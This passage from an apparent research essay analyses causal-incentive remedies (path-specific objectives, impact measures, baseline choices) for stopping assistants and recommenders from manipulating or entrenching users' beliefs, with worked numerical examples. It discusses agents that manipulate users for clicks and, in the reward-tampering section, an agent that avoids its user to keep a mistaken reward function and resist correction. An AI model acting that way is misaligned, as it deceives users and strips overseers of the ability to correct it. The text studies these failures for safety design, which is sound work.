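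The proof holds only if the imputed value, which is the value used for Z in the objective, is independent of the agent's action. Suppose a developer estimates what a user would have believed by surveying her after the conversation. The assistant can influence her answers, which creates a new causal chain from its action through her view to the estimate and then to the reward. If the assistant gains from her holding the old view, it would again have a reason to keep her from changing it.

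### Holding and pushing use the same arrow

The proof applies whether the agent would like to change the belief in some direction or hold it fixed, because the inequality that defines the incentive does not distinguish between these cases. A single arrow in the causal diagram represents both kinds of influence, so cutting it removes the reward for both.

In the three-action example, let N be the default action. Under N, the user adopts the new view with probability 0.6. The objective uses this probability to calculate the later reward for every action, so each action's later reward is 3 − 2 × 0.6 = 1.8.

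| Action | Immediate reward | Later reward with her real view | Ordinary total | Later reward with the imputed view | Path-specific total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, act neutrally | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| E, confirm the old view | 1.2 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| P, push the new view | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

E no longer gains 1.0 through her belief. If we swap the later rewards, the imputed later reward is 2.2 and the totals are 3.2, 3.4 and 3.2. The same swap made the ordinary assistant switch from holding to pushing, but it doesn't change the order of the path-specific totals.

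Under the path-specific objective, the gain from holding a user's beliefs fixed is zero for every user, whatever the scale of the later rewards. For the ordinary assistant, the gain was largest for users who were about to change their minds.

E still scores 0.2 higher than N, because the user enjoys agreement and that reward does not pass through her belief. The assistant therefore makes the same choice as before, and she is just as likely to keep her old view, though this is now a side effect. The path-specific objective changes the choice when N has the higher immediate reward. If N's immediate reward were 1.3, the ordinary assistant would still choose E, by 4.0 to 3.1, while the path-specific assistant would choose N, by 3.1 to 3.0.

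Whether the same argument covers entrenchment depends on what the designer includes in the delicate state, Z. Suppose Z records which view a user holds but not how confident she is, and confident users click more. Her confidence then belongs to the robust state. The designer has cut the arrow from her confidence to her later view, so the assistant gains nothing from making that view harder to change. But it still gains from the extra clicks, so it has an incentive to make her more confident. Including confidence in Z would remove that incentive.

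### Cat posts and panda posts

An example from an online discussion of the recommender design shows an agent no longer being rewarded for changing someone's mind. A recommender lines up five posts. The user sees the next post only if she clicks on the current one, and otherwise she leaves. She clicks on a cat post with probability 0.5 and on a panda post with probability 0.4. But once she clicks on a panda post, she becomes so fond of pandas that she clicks on every later panda post.

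Five cat posts yield an expected 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125 clicks, or about 0.97. Five panda posts yield an expected 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 clicks, because a user who clicks on the first one clicks on all five. A recommender that maximizes real clicks therefore shows pandas.

A recommender that uses a model of her original opinions uses a probability of 0.4 for every panda post. It scores the five pandas at 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + 0.0256 + 0.01024, or about 0.66, and shows cats. Pandas would actually bring 2.0 clicks, but about 1.34 of those come from her change of mind, and the recommender's score leaves them out. Showing cats therefore brings about one fewer actual click per user than showing pandas would.

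The score for each sequence still reflects that a click keeps her on the site, where she may click again. Only her opinion of pandas is in the delicate state, so the recommender can still plan to keep her reading by showing posts she already likes.

### Not intending an effect, avoiding it and preventing it

Farquhar and colleagues describe their agent as one that doesn't intend to affect the delicate state, and they take the link between intention and incentives from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's work on blame and responsibility. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives its own formal definition of intention and proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. By this definition too, an agent in the cut model cannot intend to change a user's view or to preserve it.

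We can add a fourth action, Q, to show how such an agent differs from one that avoids the effect or keeps the state constant. In Q, the assistant answers a factual question the user has asked. This earns an immediate reward of 1.5, because she wanted the answer, and raises her chance of adopting the new view to 0.9.

| Action | Starting-state penalty, λ = 2 | Natural-shift penalty, λ = 3 | Path-specific objective |
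|---|---|---|---|
| N, act neutrally | 1.6 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| E, confirm the old view | 3.8 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| P, push the new view | 0.2 | 1.05 | 2.8 |
| Q, answer her question | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.3 |

The starting-state penalty makes the assistant protect the old view. The natural-shift penalty makes it act neutrally by leaving her question unanswered, because the answer would make her more likely to change her mind. The path-specific objective makes it answer, because she values the answer and any change in her view does not count for or against answering.

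The drawback of this indifference is that the totals would be the same if Q were a misleading answer that she liked just as much. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim safety only for delicate states that are also stable, meaning that unmotivated behaviour is unlikely to harm them.

An agent without the incentive can still respond to changes it did not set out to cause. If the user changes her mind after talking to a friend, the assistant can take her new view into account in its next decision and adapt its help.

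Unlike Taylor's formula, the path-specific objective can also take account of evidence that a change is coming. A comment on Taylor's post gives an example in which a coin toss alone determines whether someone will press the button. The agent sees the coin but ignores it when choosing what to make, because Taylor's formula draws the button's state independently of the coin. Farquhar and colleagues instead use the value the delicate state would have had in the same circumstances. If a user mentions that she has almost decided to change her mind, the imputed value can reflect this.

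### Why experiments cannot measure the objective over several steps

To calculate the objective exactly, a designer has to know what would have happened to the same person under a different action. Pearl notes that a direct test would require treating the same patients twice, once with a drug and once without.

For a single step, the designer can estimate the value used in the objective from two groups of users. The designer acts neutrally with the first group and records the share who adopt the new view, say 60 percent. With the second group, the designer tries action E and measures the later reward from users with each view. Weighting those rewards 60 to 40 gives the value, provided that no hidden factor affects both a user's view and the later reward.

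This method usually fails over several steps. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, prove that experiments cannot determine a path-specific effect if the diagram contains a "recanting witness", a variable that the action affects along a kept path and that affects the outcome along both a kept path and a cut one. This variable has to behave on the kept path as if the agent had taken the real action, and on the cut path as if the agent had taken the default action.

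Avin and colleagues give an example with AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS patients. AZT can cause pneumonia, which affects survival directly and also leads doctors to prescribe antibiotics. We might want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. Pneumonia is then a recanting witness, so no experiment can answer this question. AZT also causes headaches, for which patients take painkillers. In this model headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so experiments can show how AZT would affect survival without the extra painkillers.

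When an agent acts over many steps, the robust state is a recanting witness. Suppose an assistant can recommend a discussion forum, and half of all users visit it whether or not the assistant recommends it. Visitors adopt a new view, and everyone else keeps the old one. The assistant earns 1 for each user who visits and holds the old view. To score the recommendation, the objective combines whether a user would visit with the recommendation and which view she would hold without it.

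If the same users visit whichever action the agent takes, every visitor would have adopted the new view anyway, and the recommendation scores 0. If the recommendation attracts exactly the users who would otherwise have stayed away, and puts off the rest, every visitor has an imputed old view, and the recommendation scores 0.5. Randomizing recommendations, visits and even views would not distinguish these two possibilities, because the results would show how many users visit after each action but not whether they are the same people.

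*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory of direct and indirect effects that future randomized trials could test, without comparing one person across two worlds. Its results are closely tied to Pearl's except when there is a recanting witness, so it does not remove the difficulty here. Avin and colleagues note that linear models are an exception. Contributions in these models add up, so it doesn't matter which users visit in both cases.

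Farquhar and colleagues therefore propose to calculate the objective in a simulation. A simulator can run the same user with the same random events under both actions, which no experiment on people can do. Outside a simulator, the designer has to assume something about how a person's responses to the two actions are related, or accept a range of possible values for the objective.

An inaccurate estimate of the delicate state does not restore the incentive, as long as the estimate does not depend on the agent's action. Suppose the designer of the three-action assistant believes that a user's natural chance of changing her mind is 0.2, when it is 0.6. This error raises the imputed later reward from 1.8 to 2.6 for every action, so the assistant still gains nothing by keeping her on the old view. With a natural-shift penalty, the same error made confirming the old view the least penalized of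 the three actions.

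## How an agent without the incentive can still hold beliefs in place

Under the path-specific objective, the assistant in the running example had nothing to gain by stopping the user from changing her mind, but it still chose to confirm her old view (E) because she enjoyed agreement. An assistant might also hold beliefs in place because part of the incentive remains, even though its designer thinks all of it is gone.

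### Freezing the standard but not the person

An agent uses a user's preferences both to value outcomes and to predict what the user will do next. A designer who wants to stop the agent from benefiting by changing those preferences might make it value every outcome by the user's original preferences, but overlook its predictions. The agent then still predicts that a user with new preferences will make different choices.

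Suppose the user chooses a course for herself after the conversation. If she still holds the old view, she picks a course worth 3 by her old standard. If she has changed her mind, she picks one worth 0 by that standard, however much she now likes it. If p is again the probability that she changes her mind, the expected later reward is 3 × (1 − p).

| Action | Immediate reward | Chance of change | Later reward by the old standard | Total |
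|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, act neutrally | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| E, confirm the old view | 1.2 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| P, push the new view | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 1.15 |

If we keep N's immediate reward but give the user the view she would have had after E, the total is 1.0 + 2.7 = 3.7, which is 1.5 more than N earns. The agent with neither remedy gained only 1.0 in this way. It still earned 1 from a user who had changed her mind, whereas under the frozen standard an agent earns nothing for what she now chooses.

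More generally, if a changed user's choice is worth v by the old standard, the agent gains 0.5 × (3 − v) by preventing the change. Freezing the standard therefore makes the problem worse whenever v is below 1. People usually choose better by standards they hold than by standards they have dropped, so v will rarely be above 3, and the agent will rarely gain by pushing the user to change. An ordinary agent may gain from holding a belief in place or from changing it, depending on which view brings the agent more reward. Freezing only the standard usually gives the agent a reason to hold the belief in place, even if it would otherwise have pushed for change. The kitchen robot that kept a person away from the onion pot had an objective of this kind.

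Using the imputed view in both places fixes this. If the agent also predicts the user's choice as if she would change her mind with probability 0.6 whatever it did, the later reward is 1.2 for every action. The totals are then 2.2 for N, 2.4 for E and 2.2 for P, so E again leads by 0.2. However, the agent's plan now relies on a false prediction. After E, 90 users in 100 still hold the old view, but the agent has prepared as if only 40 would.

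### Agents that protect their own reward function

The same mistake can arise when the preferences are the agent's own. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines which agents have a reason to interfere with the reward function they are maximizing. In its running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a small grid. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for each object between −1 and +1.

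A standard agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. One way to prevent this is to have the agent evaluate its plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by arranging to receive higher rewards later. But this leaves open how the agent predicts its own future actions, and Everitt and colleagues find that the answer decides whether it resists correction:

- An agent that expects to follow whatever reward function it has later will avoid the user. A correction would make it collect diamonds, which its current reward function penalizes. It therefore preserves the mistake and gathers rocks.
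- An agent that plans as if it would always follow its current reward function has no reason to avoid the user or to step on the tiles. It accepts the correction when it comes, and gathers diamonds.

Both agents judge outcomes by a fixed standard. The agent that resists correction also foresees that changing its standard will change its behaviour, just as the assistant above foresaw that a changed user would choose a different course.

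For both agents, these results assume that the reward function is "private", meaning that it affects the world only through what the agent does, and that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on later versions of the reward function. For the agent that preserves its reward function, Everitt and colleagues also assume that the reward function carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter it to learn something from the user's reaction.

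The privacy assumption fails for people. An agent's reward function might sit on a computer and affect nothing until the agent acts, but a person acts on her preferences herself, by voting, shopping and arguing with her friends. An agent that has learned her preferences and ignores future updates to its own copy may therefore still predict what she will do if she changes her mind. To make the agent indifferent to that change, the designer has to freeze her predicted behaviour as well as the agent's.

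A developer could choose the wrong kind of agent without noticing. Of two common reinforcement learning methods, SARSA estimates an action's value from how the agent will actually behave afterwards, while Q-learning assumes the agent will take the best available actions. Everitt and colleagues cite earlier analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA naturally produce agents that take future changes to their reward function into account, and that Q-learning may produce agents that ignore them. They think the better choice depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. That trade-off is harder to accept for a person's beliefs, because an agent that protected them from accidents would have to judge which of the person's changes of mind were accidental.

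Another design in the paper comes closer to the path-specific objective. The agent maximizes the reward function the user would have ended up giving it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. Under similar assumptions, this agent has no reason to push the reward function in any direction, but it can still gain by learning what that function would have been. Everitt and colleagues mostly welcome this because the agent learns more about the intended task, but they warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user about her preferences.

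### When another variable stands in for the belief

Imputing the belief everywhere can still leave part of the incentive in place, because another variable may carry the same information. In a counterexample from the online discussion of the redesigned recommender, a mobile game matches new players with opponents and earns money when they buy equipment. It sells a wooden spoon, a longsword, and a much more expensive flaming sword with sparkles and sound effects. New players know that the two swords are equally good in a fight and that the spoon is worse.

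The game can match her with a stronger player who carries the longsword or with an equally strong one who carries the flaming sword. Either way, she loses and learns that a sword is useful. After losing to the longsword, she still thinks the two swords are equally good and buys the cheaper one, but after losing to the flaming sword, she overrates it and buys it. If, for example, the longsword costs 5 and the flaming sword costs 20, the game earns four times as much by matching her with the player who carries the flaming sword.

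The designer now rewards the game for what the player would have bought based on her original ranking of the items. Since she originally thought the swords were equal, the predicted purchase is the longsword in both cases. Each opponent scores 5, so the game gains nothing by misleading her.

This works because she learns only that a sword is useful from either match, which doesn't reveal how she ranks the two swords. If her knowledge of the game also includes which weapon beat her, that knowledge is correlated with her ranking, and the objective keeps the knowledge while replacing the ranking. Almost every past player who remembers losing to the flaming sword also came to overrate it, and bought it. A program trained on those purchases has hardly any examples of players with that memory and an unchanged ranking, so it may attribute the purchase to the memory. It then predicts a sale of 20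 after a loss to the flaming sword, even when the designer restores the original ranking. The game therefore picks the same opponent as before, although it has no instrumental control incentive on the ranking.

Carey and colleagues warned of this when they proposed the redesign, writing that the lack of an incentive on one variable is only meaningful in practice if no variables act as "proxies" for one another. The counterexample does not refute the graphical criterion, and Everitt and colleagues accept that an agent may influence a variable as a side effect of pursuing something else. The critics answered that "side effect" understates the danger. If two variables carry information about each other, training can produce an agent that behaves as if it were deliberately manipulating the protected one.

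Another participant in the discussion found the example unclear about whether the harm lies in the extra sales or in the player's false ranking. He preferred to say that the redesign "suppresses" the incentive instead of removing it, since there may still be other ways to get the same reward. He also added the missing causal links. What the player learns affects how she ranks the swords, and the choice of opponent can affect sales in other ways, for example if the opponent steals her possessions and she has to replace them. The designer can then score the game as if neither her knowledge nor her ranking had changed. But each variable treated this way leaves the game with fewer ways to earn money, and if the designer did this for enough variables, it would be simpler to pick opponents at random.

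The remedy depends on whether the memory really causes the purchase. If it doesn't, the problem is a prediction error, and the designer could reduce it by collecting data on players who remember the flaming sword but still rank it correctly. If it does, the prediction is right and the game has a second way to sell the sword. More data would not help, and the designer would have to decide whether to protect the memory too. The causal diagram doesn't determine which variables to protect, because we can add a new variable in the middle of any arrow without changing the diagram's predictions.

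The same leak can favour keeping a belief fixed. Suppose the assistant's material affects both the user's view and the news sources she follows, and that the chances of her changing her view and of her switching sources are each 0.6 after N, 0.1 after E and 0.95 after P. The designer protects her view but leaves her sources in the robust part of the state. The ordinary assistant earned 2 more from a user with the old view than from one with the new view. Let s be the share of this difference that depends on her sources.

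| Action | Path-specific total, s = 0 | Path-specific total, s = 0.5 | Path-specific total, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, act neutrally | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| E, confirm the old view | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| P, push the new view | 2.8 | 2.45 | 2.1 |

E's lead over N is 0.2 + s. When s is 1, the totals match those of the assistant with no remedy. The assistant still has no incentive to influence her view, but it has one to influence her sources, and the action that keeps her sources the same also keeps her view the same. Raising N's immediate reward to 1.3 made the path-specific assistant act neutrally, but even a small leak can undo this, because the assistant chooses E again once s exceeds 0.1.

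Adding her sources to the delicate state would close this route. But for an assistant that recommends news, it would also remove much of the feedback on whether its recommendations are any good.

### When the score already contains the incentive

An agent can also appear to lack the incentive because of how someone has drawn its diagram. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, gives an example he credits to the researcher Paul Christiano, in which a Q-learning agent acts in a world with two time steps. If we treat the whole system as an agent that maximizes reward, it may have an instrumental control incentive on the next state of the world. But the system contains a function that scores each action by its expected reward, and we could instead treat the part that picks the highest score as the agent. Its effect on the next state is then only a side effect of maximizing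 the score, so the incentive disappears from the diagram. The physical system is the same in both cases, and Carey points out that its influence on the next state may still be finely tuned to the agent's objective.

A developer could make this mistake with an assistant by training a scoring program on long-run engagement and then using a simple rule to pick the highest-scoring post. In a diagram where the score is the utility, no path runs through the user's opinion. Yet if users who keep their old opinions click more, the program has learned to give higher scores to posts that keep those opinions in place. A designer has to examine where the scores came from, as well as how the system uses them, to rule out the incentive. Carey says further research is needed on how much these analyses depend on such modelling choices.

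### Influence that earns the agent nothing

Even if the designer makes none of these mistakes and the assistant gains nothing through the user's belief, E still leads N by 0.2. At least half of users would have changed their minds after N but keep their old view after E because they like being agreed with. If the confirming material also makes them surer of that view, the assistant has entrenched it without anyone intending to.

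This is why Farquhar and colleagues claim safety only for stable states, although their guarantee about incentives also holds for unstable ones. Carey makes the same point about several proposals that impute a fixed value to a variable, including methods for stopping AI systems from making self-fulfilling predictions. He writes that in each case, when the variable will be robust to unintentional influence remains an open question.

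A small difference in reward can produce as large a side effect as a big one. If E's lead were 0.001 instead of 0.2, an assistant that always took the best action would still choose E, and the same number of users would keep their old view. The effect can also grow over repeated conversations. Suppose a user's chance of dropping the old view stays the same from one conversation to the next, and nobody returns to it. After three neutral conversations, about 6% of users would still hold the old view (0.4³ = 0.064), compared with about 73% after three conversations in which the assistant confirms it (0.9³ = 0.729).

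Stability is more plausible when the direct reward has little to do with the effect on beliefs. If users like jokes, and jokes don't affect their politics, an assistant that learns to tell jokes should do little political harm. In a case Carey describes, however, the videos that persuade users are also the ones they would have preferred to click on before their preferences changed. This overlap seems even more likely for material that keeps a view in place, since people often enjoy hearing their views confirmed. An objective that scores posts by a user's original opinions would directly reward such material.

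If every post available to a recommender changes opinions in some way, the recommender has no harmless choice and will influence its users even if it picks posts at random. Causal diagrams cannot show how stable people's beliefs are, which is an empirical question.

### The impact incentive

Since an instrumental control incentive does not cover these side effects, Carey defines a wider notion, the impact incentive, in a chapter that extends the earlier work on agent incentives. It compares what happens to a variable W under an optimal policy π with what happens under a baseline policy π′, using a distance measure δ and a threshold c greater than zero. An impact incentive exists if every optimal policy satisfies

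E[δ(W under π, W under π′)] > c

for some setting of the model's chance factors, which are the same on both sides of the comparison. The definition requires only that optimal behaviour moves W away from the baseline, whether or not the agent gains by moving it.

The path-specific assistant's optimal action is E. Let the baseline policy be N, and let the distance be 1 if the user would end up with different views after E than after N, and 0 otherwise. For any user who would change her mind after N but not after E, the distance is 1, so the assistant has an impact incentive for every c below 1, even though it no longer has an instrumental control incentive on her view. If N's immediate reward is 1.3, the assistant acts neutrally and has neither incentive.

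The phrase "every optimal policy" makes the definition narrower than it first appears. Suppose the user does not particularly enjoy agreement, so that E's immediate reward is 1.0. All three actions then have a path-specific total of 2.8. Acting neutrally is one of the optimal policies, so there is no impact incentive relative to N. But the assistant may still choose E, because nothing in the objective favours one action over another. The choice might depend on an incidental detail such as how the training process breaks ties.

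Carey also proves a graphical criterion. A diagram with one decision allows an impact incentive on a variable exactly when the decision has a directed path to that variable and a directed path to utility. The variable does not have to lie on the path to utility, as it does for an instrumental control incentive. The proof that both paths are necessary is short:

- If the decision has no path to the variable, the variable is the same under every policy, so its distance from the baseline is always zero.
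- If the decision has no path to utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline policy, whose distance from itself is zero.

For the other direction, Carey constructs a case where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and the model copies that number along both paths. A utility-maximizing agent must choose 1, while the baseline policy chooses 0, so the variable always differs from its baseline value.

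The redesigned recommender meets the criterion because its posts still affect both opinions and the reward. The redesign removes the arrow from opinions to reward, but the criterion doesn't depend on that arrow. To rule out an impact incentive from the diagram alone, a designer would have to ensure that posts had no effect on opinions, or no effect on the reward. The first is usually impossible, and the second would leave the recommender with no reason to choose one post over another. However, the criterion shows only that an impact is possible, and Carey notes that graphical criteria can't be used to measure how strong an incentive is. To tell a harmless recommender from a harmful one, we would need to know how posts actually affect people.

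### What impact measures are for

Carey calls the change penalties discussed earlier "impact measures". Penalizing the distance between a variable and its baseline gives the smallest possible impact incentive, by that measure of distance, for a given level of expected utility. But the penalty also makes the agent's reward depend on the variable. If the agent's policy affects the variable, this creates an instrumental control incentive to keep it close to the baseline. An impact measure therefore limits side effects by giving the agent a reason to control the variable, whereas the path-specific objective removes the instrumental control incentive but does not limit side effects.

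Carey therefore recommends the two methods for different problems. If designers worry that a recommender will deliberately manipulate its users, he suggests a path-specific objective, which leaves users free to discover new interests. If designers know how a variable ought to behave and want to prevent any drift, he suggests an impact measure. In his example, politically motivated content creators lead users towards extremism, and the designers want the recommender to defend users by suppressing that content.

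This example depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is a neutral recommender that would have shown the creators' videos anyway, users would have drifted under the baseline too, and the impact measure would penalize the recommender for protecting them. In Carey's diagram, the baseline is what users would have believed after seeing inert posts, which excludes the creators' influence. This baseline gives the recommender a reason to suppress extremist videos, but also to suppress an accurate article that would have changed people's minds. The defence against extremism and the interference described earlier are the same behaviour, and distinguishing them requires a judgement about which beliefs should change.

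Some of this is easier to measure than the path-specific objective. Carey suggests comparing the distributions of views under the agent's policy and the baseline policy, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Designers could estimate both distributions by experiment, without knowing what the same person would have believed under each policy. In the running example, the divergence from N is about 0.55 for E and 0.33 for P, so preventing change has the larger impact by this measure. Like the average, though, the divergence would miss prevented changes that the agent offsets by converting other users.

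A designer could also use both remedies at once. Under the path-specific objective alone, E's total is 0.2 higher than N's. Subtracting λ × |p − 0.6| makes the totals 2.8 for N, 3.0 − 0.5λ for E and 2.8 − 0.35λ for P, so the assistant acts neutrally once λ exceeds 0.4, compared with 2.4 for the penalty alone. For a user whose natural chance of changing her mind is q, the threshold falls from 2 + 0.2 / (q − 0.1) to 0.2 / (q − 0.1), because the penalty no longer has to outweigh what the assistant gained through her belief. The threshold also no longer depends on the scale of the later rewards.

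However, the combination brings back an incentive to control her view, and the penalty is again sensitive to a wrong estimate. If the designer again estimates her natural chance of changing at 0.2 instead of 0.6, E's lead becomes 0.2 + 0.3λ, so a stronger penalty gives the assistant more reason to keep her view unchanged.

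## Choosing the baseline: what the agent is told to assume about the person

Both remedies need a value for what the person would have believed if the agent had acted differently. The running example simply set the natural chance that the user changes her mind at 0.6. A real designer has to choose how to produce that number, and the choice affects what the agent does.

### Three ways to set the imputed value

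Suppose an assistant plans what to send a user over the next six months, and her political view is the delicate state. The objective needs a view to assume for each month. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways of supplying one:

- Policy baseline: the designer picks a trustworthy default policy, simulates how the user's view would develop under it, and uses the result.
- State baseline: the designer writes a rule for how views develop from one step to the next. If one in ten people with the old view drops it each month and nobody returns to it, the chance that she still holds it after six months is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent.
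- Fixed state: the designer assumes that her view stays as it is, so the chance is 100 percent.

Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of the users and their surroundings. The state baseline requires only knowledge of how views normally change. The fixed-state baseline is the easiest to use and suits views that change little. All three remove the instrumental control incentive, as long as the imputed value doesn't depend on the agent's action. If the designer imputed the views that the agent's own actions would produce, the agent would have its ordinary objective again.

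### Today's view or the original one

Farquhar and colleagues describe the fixed state in two ways. Their table of methods uses the current state, meaning the state when the decision is made. Their text suggests the initial state, and their recommender test uses each user's initial preferences throughout. The two states are the same at the first decision but differ once the user changes.

Suppose a reader holds one view in January and adopts another in March after talking to a friend. In April, an assistant that uses her current state as the baseline plans for her new view, while one that uses her initial state still plans for the old one, and will do so for as long as it runs. The earlier claim that a path-specific agent can adapt to changes it did not cause therefore holds for the current state but not for the initial one. The redesigned recommender that predicts clicks from a user's original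 opinions uses the initial state.

When the baseline is the person's current state, the designer has to score the January action by calculating every later reward with her January view. If each month's reward used the view she held that month, and training maximized the sum, the January action could raise the April reward by changing her view, so the agent would again have an incentive to influence her. Using the initial state rules out this mistake because that state never changes.

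Updating also means accepting whatever has already happened to her. If the January material made her surer of her view, the April calculation starts from that greater certainty. Carroll and colleagues raise a similar doubt about periodically retraining a model of someone's preferences. Once a system has locked in a person's preferences, she may say again that she wants to stay as she is.

### How an out-of-date value can entrench a belief

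Suppose the natural chance that the user changes her mind is higher, at 0.8, and the assistant fixes her later content in advance by signing her up for one of two newsletters. Newsletter A is worth 3 to a reader with the old view, and newsletter B is worth 1 to a reader with the new view. Each is worth nothing to a reader with the other view.

If the imputed value is the natural chance, A scores 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and B scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the assistant picks B. If her view is instead frozen at the old one, A scores 3 and B scores 0, so the assistant picks A.

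Suppose also that A rebuts in advance the arguments she would have met elsewhere, which lowers the probability that they persuade her from 0.8 to 0.3. B has no effect on her view.

| Newsletter | Score with the natural baseline | Score with the view frozen | Reward with her real view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 3 | 2.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

An ordinary agent, which maximizes the last column, picks A. It has an incentive to influence her view, because 1.5 of A's 2.1 comes from making her harder to persuade. The agent with the frozen value has no such incentive, since A would score 3 even if it had no effect on anyone's view. It picks A because it assumes that she will keep the old view. Both agents produce the same outcome. Out of a hundred users, fifty who would have changed their minds keep the old view, and another thirty change their minds anyway and receive a newsletter worthless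 to them.

The frozen value is an extreme case of underestimating how much people change. In this example, the natural baseline favours B only if the natural chance of change is above 0.75, so a designer who estimated it at 0.7 would get the same result as one who assumed no change. An error in the imputed value does not restore the incentive to influence beliefs, but it can still lead the agent to choose content that holds a belief in place.

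### When the default action already confirms the belief

The quality of a policy baseline depends on its default policy. A company might use its existing product as the default, or random recommendations, which researchers have used as a stand-in for natural shifts. Carroll and colleagues analyse a recommender that can show either news or clickbait. They treat showing news as doing nothing because a recommender based on upvotes would probably show news, though they call the choice somewhat arbitrary.

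Suppose the existing product in the three-action example always confirms the old view, and the designer uses that action (E) as the default. The supposedly natural chance of change is then 0.1. The natural-shift penalty becomes λ × |p − 0.1|, and the imputed later reward becomes 3 − 2 × 0.1 = 2.8.

| Action | Natural-shift penalty, λ = 3 | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|
| N, act neutrally | 1.3 | 3.8 |
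| E, confirm the old view | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| P, push the new view | −0.45 | 3.8 |

The penalty now favours preserving the entrenchment that the earlier product produced. It counts neutral behaviour as influence, because 50 more users in every 100 would change their minds under N than under E. E's lead over N is 1.2 + 0.5λ, the same as when the penalty measured distance from the starting state. Because this lead grows with λ, a heavier penalty makes the problem worse.

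The path-specific ranking does not change, because the utility in this example is a sum, f(action) + g(view). With an imputed view, g is the same for every action, so a bad default shifts every total by the same amount. E leads by 0.2, as it did when N was the default. If N's immediate reward were 1.3, the assistant would still act neutrally, since N would total 4.1 and E 4.0.

The newsletters are different, because the value of each one depends on the reader's view. If the default leaves only a 0.1 chance of change, A scores 2.7 and B scores 0.1, so the assistant picks A, as it did with the frozen value. The value of news and advice usually depends on a person's views, so the default will often matter in practice.

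The agent's own current policy can also serve as the default. Farquhar and colleagues interpret an earlier method against reward tampering, called decoupled approval, in this way. The imputed value is then a separate sample of what the current policy would produce. Applied to the newsletters, this makes either choice self-confirming:

- If the policy sends A, the chance of change is 0.3. A scores 2.1 and B scores 0.3, so the agent keeps sending A.
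- If the policy sends B, the chance is 0.8. A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.8, so the agent keeps sending B.

Which newsletter users receive depends on where training happened to start. Farquhar and colleagues keep the imputed value independent of the current policy for a separate reason. The usual proofs that training converges require this independence.

### Eight ways to decide whose preferences count

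Even with a perfect simulation, the designer would still have to decide whether the natural course of a person's views is the right one to serve. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the more general question of which version of a changing person an AI system should try to satisfy. In their framework, the person's state of mind determines how she scores each of the system's actions, and those actions can change her state of mind.

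| Objective | Whose standard scores each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at that step | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Earlier versions of her have no say, so the system has even freer rein to influence her |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Lock-in |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as she would have been without the system | The system gives up on helping her improve on that course, and may still influence her |
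| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, if her preferences follow their natural course | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person at that step, ignoring all later steps | The system is less capable, and some influence pays off in a single step |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer picks | The designer has to make the value judgement |
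| ParetoUD | Every version, none of whom may expect to do worse than if the system did nothing | Doing nothing is often the only option |

Carroll and colleagues list the path-specific objective among the approaches that resemble the natural-shifts reward. They adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show how that reward can go wrong. Derek badly wants to be a poet but does nothing about it. If his assistant encouraged him, he would start writing and then hate being a poet. Without the assistant, he would have kept his ambition, so the natural-shifts reward scores outcomes by that ambition, and the assistant encourages him. A path-specific objective that treated Derek's wants as the delicate state and his career as part of the robust state would also lead the assistant to encourage him. The assistant would gain nothing by making him hate being a poet, but would do so as a side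 effect.

The constrained objective is the strictest of the eight about influence, since it allows only policies under which the person's preferences develop with the same probabilities as they would without the system. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, this leaves inaction as the only policy. But our three-action example reveals a gap in the constraint. Suppose the assistant can choose at random, and it confirms the old view with probability 0.41 and pushes the new one with probability 0.59. The overall chance of change is then 0.6, the same as the natural chance, so the policy meets the constraint. Its expected total is about 2.88, more than the 2.8 from acting neutrally, so the best permitted policy never acts neutrally with any user.

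ParetoUD (Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability) allows influence if every version of the person would accept it. Among policies that meet this condition, it picks one that could not be improved for one version without making another worse off. In four of the five worked examples, it recommends doing nothing. In the fifth, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. ParetoUD recommends that the assistant make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. Carroll and colleagues find it hard to say whether this is acceptable.

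They conclude that all eight objectives either lead to undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples show that each objective can fail, but don't measure how often it would fail with real people. Two of the examples give a stronger reason not to look for a single formula. In one, an assistant can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which he would hate beforehand but welcome afterwards. In the other, an assistant can nudge Diana off the couch to exercise, which she resents when tired but welcomes once she has started. Both examples have the same numbers, so no rule that uses only the numbers can treat them differently. A default of doing nothing, for instance, protects Bob but also leaves Diana on the couch.

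### What people want to want

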